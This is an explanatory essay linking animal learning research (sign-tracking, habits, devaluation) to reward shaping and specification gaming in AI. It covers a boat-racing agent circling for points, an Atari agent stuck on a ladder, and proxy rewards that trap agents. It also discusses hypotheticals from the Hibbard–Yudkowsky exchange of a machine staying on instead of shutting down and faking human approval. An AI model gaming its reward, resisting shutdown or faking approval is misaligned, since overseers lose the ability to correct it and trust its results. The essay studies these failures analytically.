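But stored value predicts the same behaviour. The rats fell ill from the sugar water when the signal was absent, so nothing had yet corrected their estimate of its value. In the worked example, such a rat would still value the light at 0.875, although the light gives no reward of its own and the rat would refuse the food. The experiment rules out that these rats pressed only because they looked forward to sugar, but it does not show whether they had a new goal or were acting on an old estimate.

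### Animals that cling to the token

Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, fairs and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) describe rewarding a raccoon with food for picking up a coin and dropping it into a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up the coin but had trouble letting go of it. When the task required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together, dipping them into the box and pulling them out again. The Brelands had to give up their planned display of a raccoon putting its savings in a piggy bank.

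Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each helping of food. They did this quickly at first. Over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them, toss them in the air and root at them again. In the end a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and did not earn enough food in a day. This happened with one pig after another, and making them hungrier made it worse.

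The Brelands called this problem "instinctive drift". Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash it, and the animals drifted toward doing these things to the coins. Stored value alone cannot explain the drift, because a pig that followed its estimates of future food would have deposited the coins promptly instead of delaying its meal by playing with them. Habit does not explain it well either, because the pigs had carried coins neatly for weeks, and carrying them is what should have become habitual.

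A closely related explanation is cue attraction, in which the coin had come to stand for food and the animal handled it as it would handle food. Hunger would then strengthen the attraction, as the Brelands saw. It is less convincing that the animals came to like coins for their own sake, because that would not explain why each species handled them the way it handles its own food. All of this evidence comes from the recollections of the Brelands, two trainers who chose their examples "more or less at random" and ran no comparison groups.

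Later laboratory experiments showed the same attraction under better control. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used two lines of rats produced by twenty generations of selective breeding, one very active in new places and the other much less so. A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere, whatever the rats did. Rats from the active line still went to the lever and handled it, which psychologists call sign-tracking. Rats from the other line went to the tray and waited there, which is called goal-tracking.

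Both lines learned at the same speed, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both. Flagel and colleagues then let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Trained rats of both lines poked more than rats that had been shown the lever and given food at unrelated times, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers. The two lines should have worked equally hard for the lever if they valued it only as a predictor of food, so the sign-trackers seem to have found something else attractive in it.

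The usual devaluation test partly supports this. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that appeared before sugar water, then made half of them ill after they drank sugar water in their home cages. Many of these rats later refused to drink it. When the lever returned, they visited the tray less but showed no less interest in the lever. Apparently, the rats that visited the tray were anticipating the sugar water, unlike those that handled the lever.

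But this persistence may fade with more training. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, sign-trackers that had trained for much longer did approach the lever less when they were full. Two earlier experiments with long training had similar results. If anything, experience seems to make the lever's appeal depend more on the current value of the food, rather than turning sign-tracking into a habit. Some evidence also suggests that the difference lies in the rat and not in the lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats later identified as sign-trackers also failed to adjust their response to a light after the food had made them ill, although they had learned about the light and the illness as well as the other rats had.

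Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release in short bursts when an animal gets an unexpected reward. According to a popular theory, these bursts carry the prediction error in the temporal-difference rule. As training goes on, they should shrink at the food, which the animal now expects, and grow at the signal. This happened in the sign-trackers but not in the goal-trackers, which had learned just as much. When the experimenters blocked dopamine during training and then tested the rats without the drug, the sign-trackers had not learned to respond to the lever, but the goal-trackers had fully learned their own response.

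Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) raise a second challenge to the theory in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. They used light to set off one-second bursts in the dopamine cells of rats that were learning that one sound followed another. If the bursts add value to whatever comes before them, the rats should have started to work for the earlier sound. They did not, although the bursts helped them learn which sound followed which. The temporal-difference rule may still describe how signals gain value, but these experiments make it doubtful that every dopamine burst acts as the rule's prediction error.

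### Acts that outlast their reasons

Besides pursuing signals of food, rats can persist in an act out of habit. Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats with a little training in pressing a lever for food pressed less after the food had made them ill, while rats with a great deal of training went on pressing. Pressing seemed to depend on the goal early in training and on the mere presence of the lever later, and this became the standard account of how habits form.

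Other experimenters have had trouble getting the same result. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) describes several exceptions. Rats that could choose between two levers, each with its own food, stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Garr and colleagues compared rats that could earn food every 15 seconds on average with rats that could earn it every 45 seconds. After moderate training, only the rats on the faster schedule responded to devaluation. After longer training, the rats on the slower schedule did too, which is the opposite of what Adams's result would suggest.

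Rats may not move steadily from goal-directed to habitual pressing as they train. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) tested separate groups of about eleven rats after 2, 8 and 16 days of practice. Only the rats with 8 days of practice pressed less when they were already full of the food they were working for. The rats at the start of training may have looked habitual because they had not yet learned what pressing was for. Ignoring devaluation therefore doesn't show that a rat has lost a purpose, since it may never have had one.

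Hu and colleagues tried to separate how fast rewards come from how many the animal has had, which earlier experiments had mixed up. In each of three experiments, they gave 24 rats fifteen sessions with two levers, which appeared in turn. A lever on the rich schedule could deliver a reward every 15 seconds on average, and a lever on the lean schedule every 90 seconds. In the first two experiments, one lever gave pellets and the other gave vanilla-flavoured sugar water, and the experimenters later spoiled one of the two foods.

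| | Rewards on the rich schedule | Rewards on the lean schedule | Who pressed less for the spoiled food |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** (separate groups) | 1,400 | 470 | The lean group only |
| **Experiment 2** (separate groups) | 470 | 1,400 | Both groups |
| **Experiment 3** (both schedules for every rat, one kind of food) | 235 | 700 | Rats pressed less on both levers |

Habits appeared only where rewards came fast and the rats had earned very many of them. On the lean schedule, pressing still depended on the food's value, even after many rewards. In the third experiment, rats whose food had been spoiled pressed less than rats whose food was still good, and the gap was larger on the rich lever than on the lean one. Yet the rats with spoiled food also kept up more of their own earlier pressing on the rich lever. Hu and colleagues suggest that fast rewards strengthen both goal-directed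 pressing and the habit, though they call this speculative.

The evidence for a difference between the groups in the first experiment is also weaker than the table suggests. The lean group clearly pressed less for the spoiled food and the rich group did not, but a direct comparison of the two effects did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rats probably do form habits, but how much practice they need depends on the schedule, the number of choices and perhaps other factors that nobody has yet isolated.

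Even the most habitual rats in these experiments had not come to value pressing for its own sake. When Hu and colleagues turned the food supply back on, both groups in the first experiment pressed less for the spoiled food than for the good food. Rats that valued pressing itself would have had no reason to press less. The habit lasted only until the rats experienced the consequences again, as we would expect if they had been acting on old information.

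### The salt that rats had only known as disgusting

An animal's interest in a signal can lag behind its needs, as in the results above, but an experiment with salt shows that it can also change before the animal has experienced any reason for the change. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained 12 rats with three levers. Soon after one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Another lever came before sugar water, and the last came before nothing. The rats had no control over any of this. They quickly learned to approach the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

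After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that make the body act as if it were badly short of salt. None of the rats had been in this state before. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without any salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared that day, sniffed it and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the lever that signaled nothing.

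A temporal-difference learner could not do this. If the salt water is worth −1, the lever's stored value would be close to −1 after 50 trials and would still be there when the lever appeared on the test day. The learner would have to taste the salt water in its new state, receive a positive reward, and meet the lever several more times before the lever became attractive. The lever attracted the rats without any of this experience. When the experimenters gave them the salt water later that day, the rats liked it, but the lever did not become more attractive.

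Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed a change to the rule that allows for this. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the pull of a signal is roughly

pull now = learned value of the outcome + log κ + discounted value of what comes next

The number κ (kappa) represents the body's current state. If nothing has changed since training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the signal keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −1 and nothing comes after the signal. If a shortage of salt raises κ to 10, its logarithm rises to about 2.3, and the signal's pull becomes −1 + 2.3 = 1.3. The signal now attracts the rat instead of repelling it, even though the rat has learned nothing since training.

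The formula describes the reversal more than it explains it, because κ can be set to whatever number fits the result. It also has to apply to salt alone, since the sugar lever became no more attractive. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered the salty taste the lever led to separately from how much they had disliked it. When the lever reminded them of the taste, they valued it according to their bodies' present need rather than a stored value. After the rats recovered from the shortage, the lever became much less attractive again, though they had not tasted the strong salt water since the test day.

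The rats were drawn to the cue itself rather than following a sensible plan. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt, and they could have waited anywhere in the cage. Rats are much worse at adjusting acts they have learned to perform for a reward. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not start doing something that would have got them salt until they had tasted it in that state. Rigoli describes a similar result with hunger, in which rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry and then ate their fill. In a test without food, they pressed as much as hungry rats did, because they had never tasted the food on a full stomach. Once pressing brought food again, they found they did not want it and soon stopped.

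The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with the sign-trackers that kept returning to the lever after sugar had made them ill. In both cases, the value of the outcome changed while the lever was absent, and the rats then encountered the lever without the outcome. The results may differ because the rats' bodies were still short of salt during the test, whereas the illness had passed and left only a memory. But the experiments also differed in the amount of training and in how the liquid reached the rat, so comparing them cannot show whether this explanation is right.

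### When the food stops for good

If an animal values a signal only because it predicts food, the signal should lose its value after appearing without food often enough. In the worked example, the light's value drops below 0.1 on the fourth trial without food, and the click's on the sixth. Conditioned reinforcers also fade in real animals, but more slowly. In the experiment by González and colleagues, the rats that worked for a sound and light pressed the lever less in the last five minutes than in the first five. The rats in the other groups slowed down too, so some of the decline may have happened because the rats lost interest in a new lever. Sharpe and colleagues noticed a similar weakening, and told their reviewers that the sounds had lost some of their power simply because the rats had heard them without food during the tests.

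Signals may fade more slowly for some animals than for others. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* cites reports that sign-trackers give up on a signal more slowly than goal-trackers, but notes that other researchers dispute that sign-trackers are inflexible. The behaviour of the Brelands' pigs grew worse over weeks, but this is consistent with fading because the coins still eventually led to food.

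Animals can stop responding to the signal that comes just before food but keep responding to an earlier one. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After the food lost its value, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. In a similar experiment with electric shocks, Rescorla presented the signal paired with the shocks on its own until the animals no longer feared it. They still feared the signal that had come before it. Rigoli takes this as evidence that animals seek or avoid the earlier signal for its own sake.

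This could equally be the delay in the worked example, where the click was still worth more than the light several trials after the food had stopped. The animals in the food experiment seem to have looked ahead from the light to the meal, but to have had only an old estimate of the tone's value. To show that the tone had terminal value, an experimenter would have to keep presenting it without the light or food until any stored estimate must have run out, and find that the animal still worked for it. If the animal stopped, that would not fully rule out terminal value, since an animal that can learn to want a tone for its own sake might also learn to stop wanting it. None of the experiments described here found a signal that kept its effect on behavior indefinitely after the food stopped.

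## Rewarding machines for intermediate steps

Rats work for a light because food has followed it, and they gradually lose interest once the food stops. An engineer training a machine can write such a signal into the reward function, so that the machine is rewarded for it whether or not anything follows. Engineers often do this because the reward for finishing a task may come too rarely for the machine to learn from it.

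Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right turns to get out of a maze, and earns a reward only at the exit. It learns nothing until it finds the exit by luck. If it turns at random and starts again after each failure, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it also earns a point for every correct turn, it can start learning at the first turn. Computer scientists call adding such rewards "shaping". The risk is that the robot may find a way to keep collecting points without ever reaching the exit.

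### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the program received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and the program earned a reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

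Klassen (2016), in lecture slides called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of four positions in front of a goal. Each step costs 1, except that the last step, into the goal, earns 100. A designer who wants to hurry the agent along adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back now earn

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent always gains from one more round trip, so it never has a reason to enter the goal.

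In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company's researchers trained an agent on this score, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them again. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the agent scored 20% more, on average, than human players. The score was probably a fair indicator of how well people raced, since they mostly want to finish the race.

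OpenAI suggested that the agent could imitate human players, receive a little human feedback, or learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish it. It did not report trying any of these methods on the boat.

### Charging for lost progress

A year after the bicycle experiments, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer first gives every situation a number, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the situation is to the goal. For each step, the designer then adds only

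extra reward = discount × potential of the next situation − potential of the current situation

The discount is a number, at most 1, by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If the discount is 1, the extra reward is the change in potential.

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4, so a round trip earns

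(−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2

This is what it would have cost without any extra rewards.

The same cancellation works on longer routes and with discounting. Write γ for the discount and Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the potentials of the situations that the agent passes through. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last are left. If γ is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero as the route gets longer, leaving −Φ₀, which depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

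The discount in the formula matters. Suppose γ is 0.9, steps carry no penalty, and the designer rewards the agent with the plain change in potential. A step forward earns 3 and a step back loses 3, but the loss comes one step later and counts for only 2.7. The agent gains 0.3 on the round trip, so circling is rewarded again.

Without discounting, the proof also needs a final situation that the agent cannot leave and where it earns nothing more, and every policy must eventually reach that situation. The potential must depend only on the situation, so for a series of checkpoints, the situation has to include a record of those already passed. Ng and his co-authors ran a test on a grid where the agent had to pick up four flags in order. The potential rose with each flag, and the situation included the flags the agent already had, so the agent could not collect the same bonus twice.

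Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, is safe in every environment. A simpler change may be safe if the designer knows more about the particular environment.

The formula preserves whatever reward the designer began with, even a bad one. Applying it to the boat's existing reward would not have helped, because that reward came entirely from the targets. The designers would first have had to make finishing the race the basic reward, and then use the targets only to set the potential.

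Klassen points out that an ideal potential would be the value function, because the agent would then learn from each step's reward whether the step was good, without waiting for later rewards. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess about what leads to reward, and experience can correct it.

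### Stuck in the middle

A clumsy reward for useful steps can produce the worst possible result, even if it leads the agent along the route that a person would take. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an example with only three states, or situations.

The agent starts in the common state, where it earns 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the middle state, where it earns −1. It can stay there and earn −1 again, or move on to the final state, where it earns a large reward M. After that it returns to the common state. Because its reward is negative, the middle state is worth visiting only as a means to the final state.

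Suppose that M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. Its average true reward per step is

(100 × 0 − 1 + 20) ÷ 102 ≈ 0.19

No policy does better than this. The worst policy is to stay in the middle state forever, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose that the proxy reward is 1 in the middle state and correct everywhere else. Moving on earns an average proxy reward of

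(100 × 0 + 1 + 20) ÷ 102 ≈ 0.21

whereas staying in the middle earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy reward therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step. The proxy reward is still twenty times higher in the final state than in the middle one. But the agent can spend less than 1% of its time in the final state, and all of its time in the middle.

The same proxy reward does no harm if the agent can get back to the final state more quickly. If ε is 1 in 15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average, so moving on earns 21 ÷ 17, or about 1.24 per step, compared with 1 for staying. The agent therefore moves on, and its true reward averages about 1.12, the highest available. The threshold is an ε of 1 in 19, where a cycle averages 21 steps and both policies earn exactly 1.

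Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error conflation, because the proxy reward mixes up the reward in a state with the value of being there. A proxy reward conflates the two if, after someone adds a constant to it and multiplies it by a positive number, it equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The degree of conflation, β, is a number above 0 and at most 1. Value here means the future reward under the best policy in excess of that policy's long-run average, since a plain total over an endless future would be infinite.

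When M is 20 and ε is 0.01, the middle state is worth 18.63 more than the common state, and the final state is worth 19.81 more. The middle state is worth nearly as much as the final one because it is only a step away from it. A proxy reward of 1 in the middle state corresponds to a β of about 0.10, which makes the proxy nine parts true reward to one part value. The agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06.

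Their first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy reward has an average true reward of −1. The proof uses an ε below β ÷ 3 and an M above 9 ÷ β². For a β of 0.1, this M is above 900, although 20 was enough in the calculation above.

The theorem shows that for any given size of error, there is an environment in which that error is ruinous, so no single level of accuracy is safe in all environments. It doesn't show that every environment is so fragile, since in any one version of the example, a small enough β does no harm.

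The problem also comes from rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state rather than for reaching it. If a designer used the same values as potentials in Ng and colleagues' formula, an agent that stayed in the middle would receive no extra reward, because its potential would not change. Over a full cycle the extra rewards would cancel, and moving on would again be the best policy.

### How learned rewards absorb value

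Designers can make this mistake without deciding to reward a means. Many now learn the reward function from people's choices, and people often choose a thing for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues imagine an assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes them and chose them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

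When the choice is between two short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual method assumes that the person adds up the reward within each clip and tends to prefer the higher total. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what is likely to happen next, so that their score for a clip is closer to

reward during the clip + value of the situation in which it ends

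Someone watching clips of chess games will often prefer the one in which a player captures the opponent's queen, even if they care only about who wins.

The second theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* covers the case where people choose in this way but the method assumes otherwise. Suppose each clip is a single step and both start in the same state. The reward in that state is the same for both, so it cancels, and the choice depends only on the values of the states where the clips end. The method doesn't account for value, so it treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, which is the highest degree of conflation (β = 1).

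The third theorem applies this to the three-state example. An agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the middle state whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) ÷ (1 − ε²)

If ε is 1 in 100, the learned reward traps the agent for any M above about 1.01. If ε is 1 in 15, it traps the agent for any M above about 1.08, even though the proxy reward of 1 was harmless at that ε. The table compares the three rewards for an M of 20 and an ε of 1 in 100, with the common state set to zero.

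| | Middle state | Final state | Average for moving on | Average for staying in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| **Proxy reward of 1 in the middle** | 1 | 20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| **Reward learned from choices** | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

Real comparisons usually use longer clips, from which the method learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and his co-authors expect the agent to get stuck in this case too, but the second and third theorems cover only single steps.

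### The top of the ladder

The closest real case comes from the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games, including this one, using reward models that had learned from comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, one agent climbed to the top rung of the ladder and stayed there indefinitely. They infer that the reward model rewarded the top rung itself because it usually leads to something good.

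This happened when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In three of the nine games, the new agent's predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. This did not happen in normal training, where they kept collecting new comparisons as the agent learned. An annotator could mark down such behaviour soon after it appeared, and they found no exploit that lasted.

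The frozen models may also have rewarded the ladder for another reason. Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points in the game, regardless of what might happen afterward. Each comparison covered 25 steps, and the reward model had to infer which of them had earned the points. It could easily have given some credit to the steps just before those.

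The human annotators provide better evidence that people reward the means to a goal. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour instead of exploring further. Human choices gave clearly worse results than the program's in three games and better results in one, where the hints about where to explore probably helped. In Montezuma's Revenge, part of the difference had other causes, including simple labelling errors and the annotators' dislike of seeing the character die, which the game's score does not penalise.

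Such cases are hard to classify. In another game, Private Eye, the agent paced left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and his co-authors think the reward model had learned to reward nearly catching the suspect, which they count as a separate error.

They name two features that make an environment vulnerable to conflation: states with a high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with a high value but a low reward that the agent can visit as often as it likes. Montezuma's Revenge has both, since completing the level ends the game but nothing stops the agent from standing on the ladder.

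Therapists treat obsessive handwashing by asking patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer and longer. Suppose an AI therapist learns its reward from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. It may learn to value the short delays because they are signs of progress. A patient who recovers stops coming and brings no more reward, so the policy with the highest proxy reward could be to ask for one-minute delays forever. The company would notice and correct this, but Marklund and his co-authors worry that the therapist would then settle on another intermediate step, which would need its own correction.

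Their other hypothetical case is a machine that its owner wants to shut down. If the learned reward gives some credit for steps towards shutdown, the machine may get the most reward by staying on and repeating them.

Neither case is an experiment. The first theorem applies only to the three-state example, and the paper leaves a more general one to future work. Its definition of conflation is also, according to the paper, probably too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two features are a reasonable guide to where problems may arise, but nobody has yet measured how often real training tasks have them or how much conflation real reward models contain.

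### Separating what people want from what they expect

If people's choices reflect both reward and value, a learner could estimate the two separately. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to the choices, one for the reward during the clip and one for the value of the situation at its end. The agent then keeps the reward function and discards the value function, which contains the person's beliefs about what leads to what. From the chess clips, the agent would ideally learn that capturing a queen has high value but no reward.

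This does not require the person's beliefs to be correct. In a simulation, two artificial people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so put a high value on the other corners. The two therefore chose differently between clips, but the method recovered the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

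In an earlier proposal, Knox and colleagues assume that people judge an action by its advantage, meaning how it compares with the best action available. If the learner uses the advantage as the reward, the best policy does not change, because the advantage equals the true reward plus a shaping reward that uses the value function as the potential. However, a person's judgment of the advantage depends on what they believe each action leads to. If the person in the simulation who believes the walls are passable prefers a move towards the wrong edge, a learner that knows the walls are solid, and assumes the person knows it too, will conclude that something at that edge is rewarding.

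Marklund and Van Roy's method also works if people only add up the rewards in a clip, because the learner can then set the value function to zero. The usual method fails if people look ahead. But the new method may not work if people judge by advantage and hold false beliefs.

Separating the two functions takes a lot of data, and it takes more when value makes up a larger part of the person's judgment. Showing the person only pairs of clips that end in the same situation can reduce the problem. The value is then the same for both clips, so any preference must come from the reward along the way. In the simulation, this made learning faster.

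The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, but real people may not. The remaining error also matters, because the proxy reward that trapped the agent in the three-state example has a typical error of only about 0.04 when both rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. More data would further reduce the error in the simulation, but how small it needs to be depends on the environment.

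### When it pays to reward a means

The reward closest to the goal is the safest for an agent that can find the best policy for whatever reward it has. Agents with short lives, poor memories or mistaken models of their surroundings may do better if they are also rewarded for intermediate steps.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this with a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The goal, which they called fitness, was to eat as often as possible. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions and counted how often the animal ate under each.

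The best reward function penalised thirst, as did every other one that beat the best function rewarding only eating. But the penalty had to be about the right size. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the animal kept itself well watered and ate too little, which is a milder form of the trap in the three-state example.

A second experiment shows more clearly why an agent may need such help. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird could not see a worm until it reached the end of the corridor, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. It planned its moves with a model of the world that left out where it had already looked, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before.

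| Reward | Average number of worms in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| **Only for eating** | 1.1 |
| **None, so the bird moved at random** | 60.5 |
| **A little for eating, and much more for actions it had not tried lately** | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about worms got stuck and did far worse than one that wandered at random. It needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and under the bird's mistaken model the best policy was one that got stuck.

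The reward's permanence also mattered in an experiment where boxes held no food during the first half of an animal's life. The best reward encouraged the animal to open boxes anyway, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. The effect of a potential-based reward could have worn off before then, because it acts only as a first guess that experience corrects. Singh and colleagues think curiosity and play evolved in animals for similar reasons. Unlike the light that a rat learns to work for, curiosity and play do not depend on earlier pairings with food and do not fade when no food follows.

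In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis conclude that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. To find such goals, Singh and his co-authors tried thousands of reward functions and counted the food the animals ate under each. An engineer who rewards intermediate steps because the goal is hard to measure cannot test the rewards this way, and has to guess how large each one should be.

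## What a machine rewarded for smiles would come to value

The mathematics of shaping describes an agent that finds the best policy for whatever reward it has. A trained machine also has to act in situations its training never covered, where its behavior depends on what it has come to value. Researchers have argued since 2001 about what a machine much like the one rewarded for smiles would want.

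### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to ensure that machines far more intelligent than people would treat people well. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he argued against governing them by rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", and proposed giving the machines values instead.

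Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser permanently into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and its predictions would count as rewards. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness, because that might reinforce behaviour that led to the deaths of unhappy people.

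In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a public mailing list that a powerful machine could satisfy this design with a drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people.

In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that a machine that only chases immediate stimuli is not intelligent. An intelligent machine needs a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions, and its model would connect happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. A baby starts with simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles, and these grow into a rich set of values about its mother. Hibbard loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

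Babies do come to value things beyond their first rewards, but a model of the world is not enough to cause this. If a machine's goal is to produce smiles and it learns that friendship makes people smile, friendship has only instrumental value to it, like opening a car door on the way to buy chocolate. If the machine finds an easier way to produce smiles, it has no reason to keep pursuing friendship. Hibbard's argument depends on machines acquiring values as babies do, and he gave no evidence that they would.

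### Recognising a smile and valuing the right thing

In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, and so would not mistake a molecular smiley for a person.

In a second email (2006), Hibbard asked Yudkowsky which of two failures he meant. In a failure of intelligence, the machine does not learn well enough to be capable of much. In a failure of friendliness, it is highly capable but acts against people's interests. Hibbard thought the smiley scenario produced the second failure by tacitly assuming the first. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls the scenario's assumptions contradictory, since the machine has to be clever enough to control the galaxy but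 too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

He also asked for a fairer test case. His preferred machine would keep relearning how to recognise people, model what makes each of them happy in the long term, and count death as the greatest possible unhappiness, so that it would never gain by killing a miserable person.

In his reply of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky accepts the distinction and says he meant a failure of friendliness. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing pixels. The difficulty is getting it to sort them into the classes people intended, because nothing in a picture marks it as a good example of a smile.

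Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) illustrates this with a story that he acknowledges may not be true. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photos of forest with camouflaged tanks and 50 without. The network then classified 100 new photos perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect clouds.

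Examples alone cannot prevent this, because many different ways of classifying pictures fit the same examples. A picture of three pixels, each black or white, can take 2³ = 8 forms. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide those eight pictures into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels four of them, 2⁴ = 16 divisions still fit the labels. Each unlabelled picture is a smile in eight of those divisions and a non-smile in the other eight. For black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible divisions is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

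Learning works in practice because learners favour some divisions over others. The count therefore proves that something besides the labels must determine which division a learner picks, but not that the learner will pick a bad one. Yudkowsky expected a bad one because people draw on many other values to decide what should count as a smile, and often decide only when an odd case comes up. Training photos contain little information about those values.

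In his last email (2006), Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what is human and what is not. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if its classifications were reinforced for agreeing with people's. He had already replaced the fixed recogniser of 2001 with one that kept learning in this way.

Such correction works only while people can still give it. Yudkowsky's first reply (2006) pointed out that a young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the smileys would vastly outnumber people's frowns. The machine could also fake agreement, for example with the tiny loudspeakers Yudkowsky imagined chirping approval.

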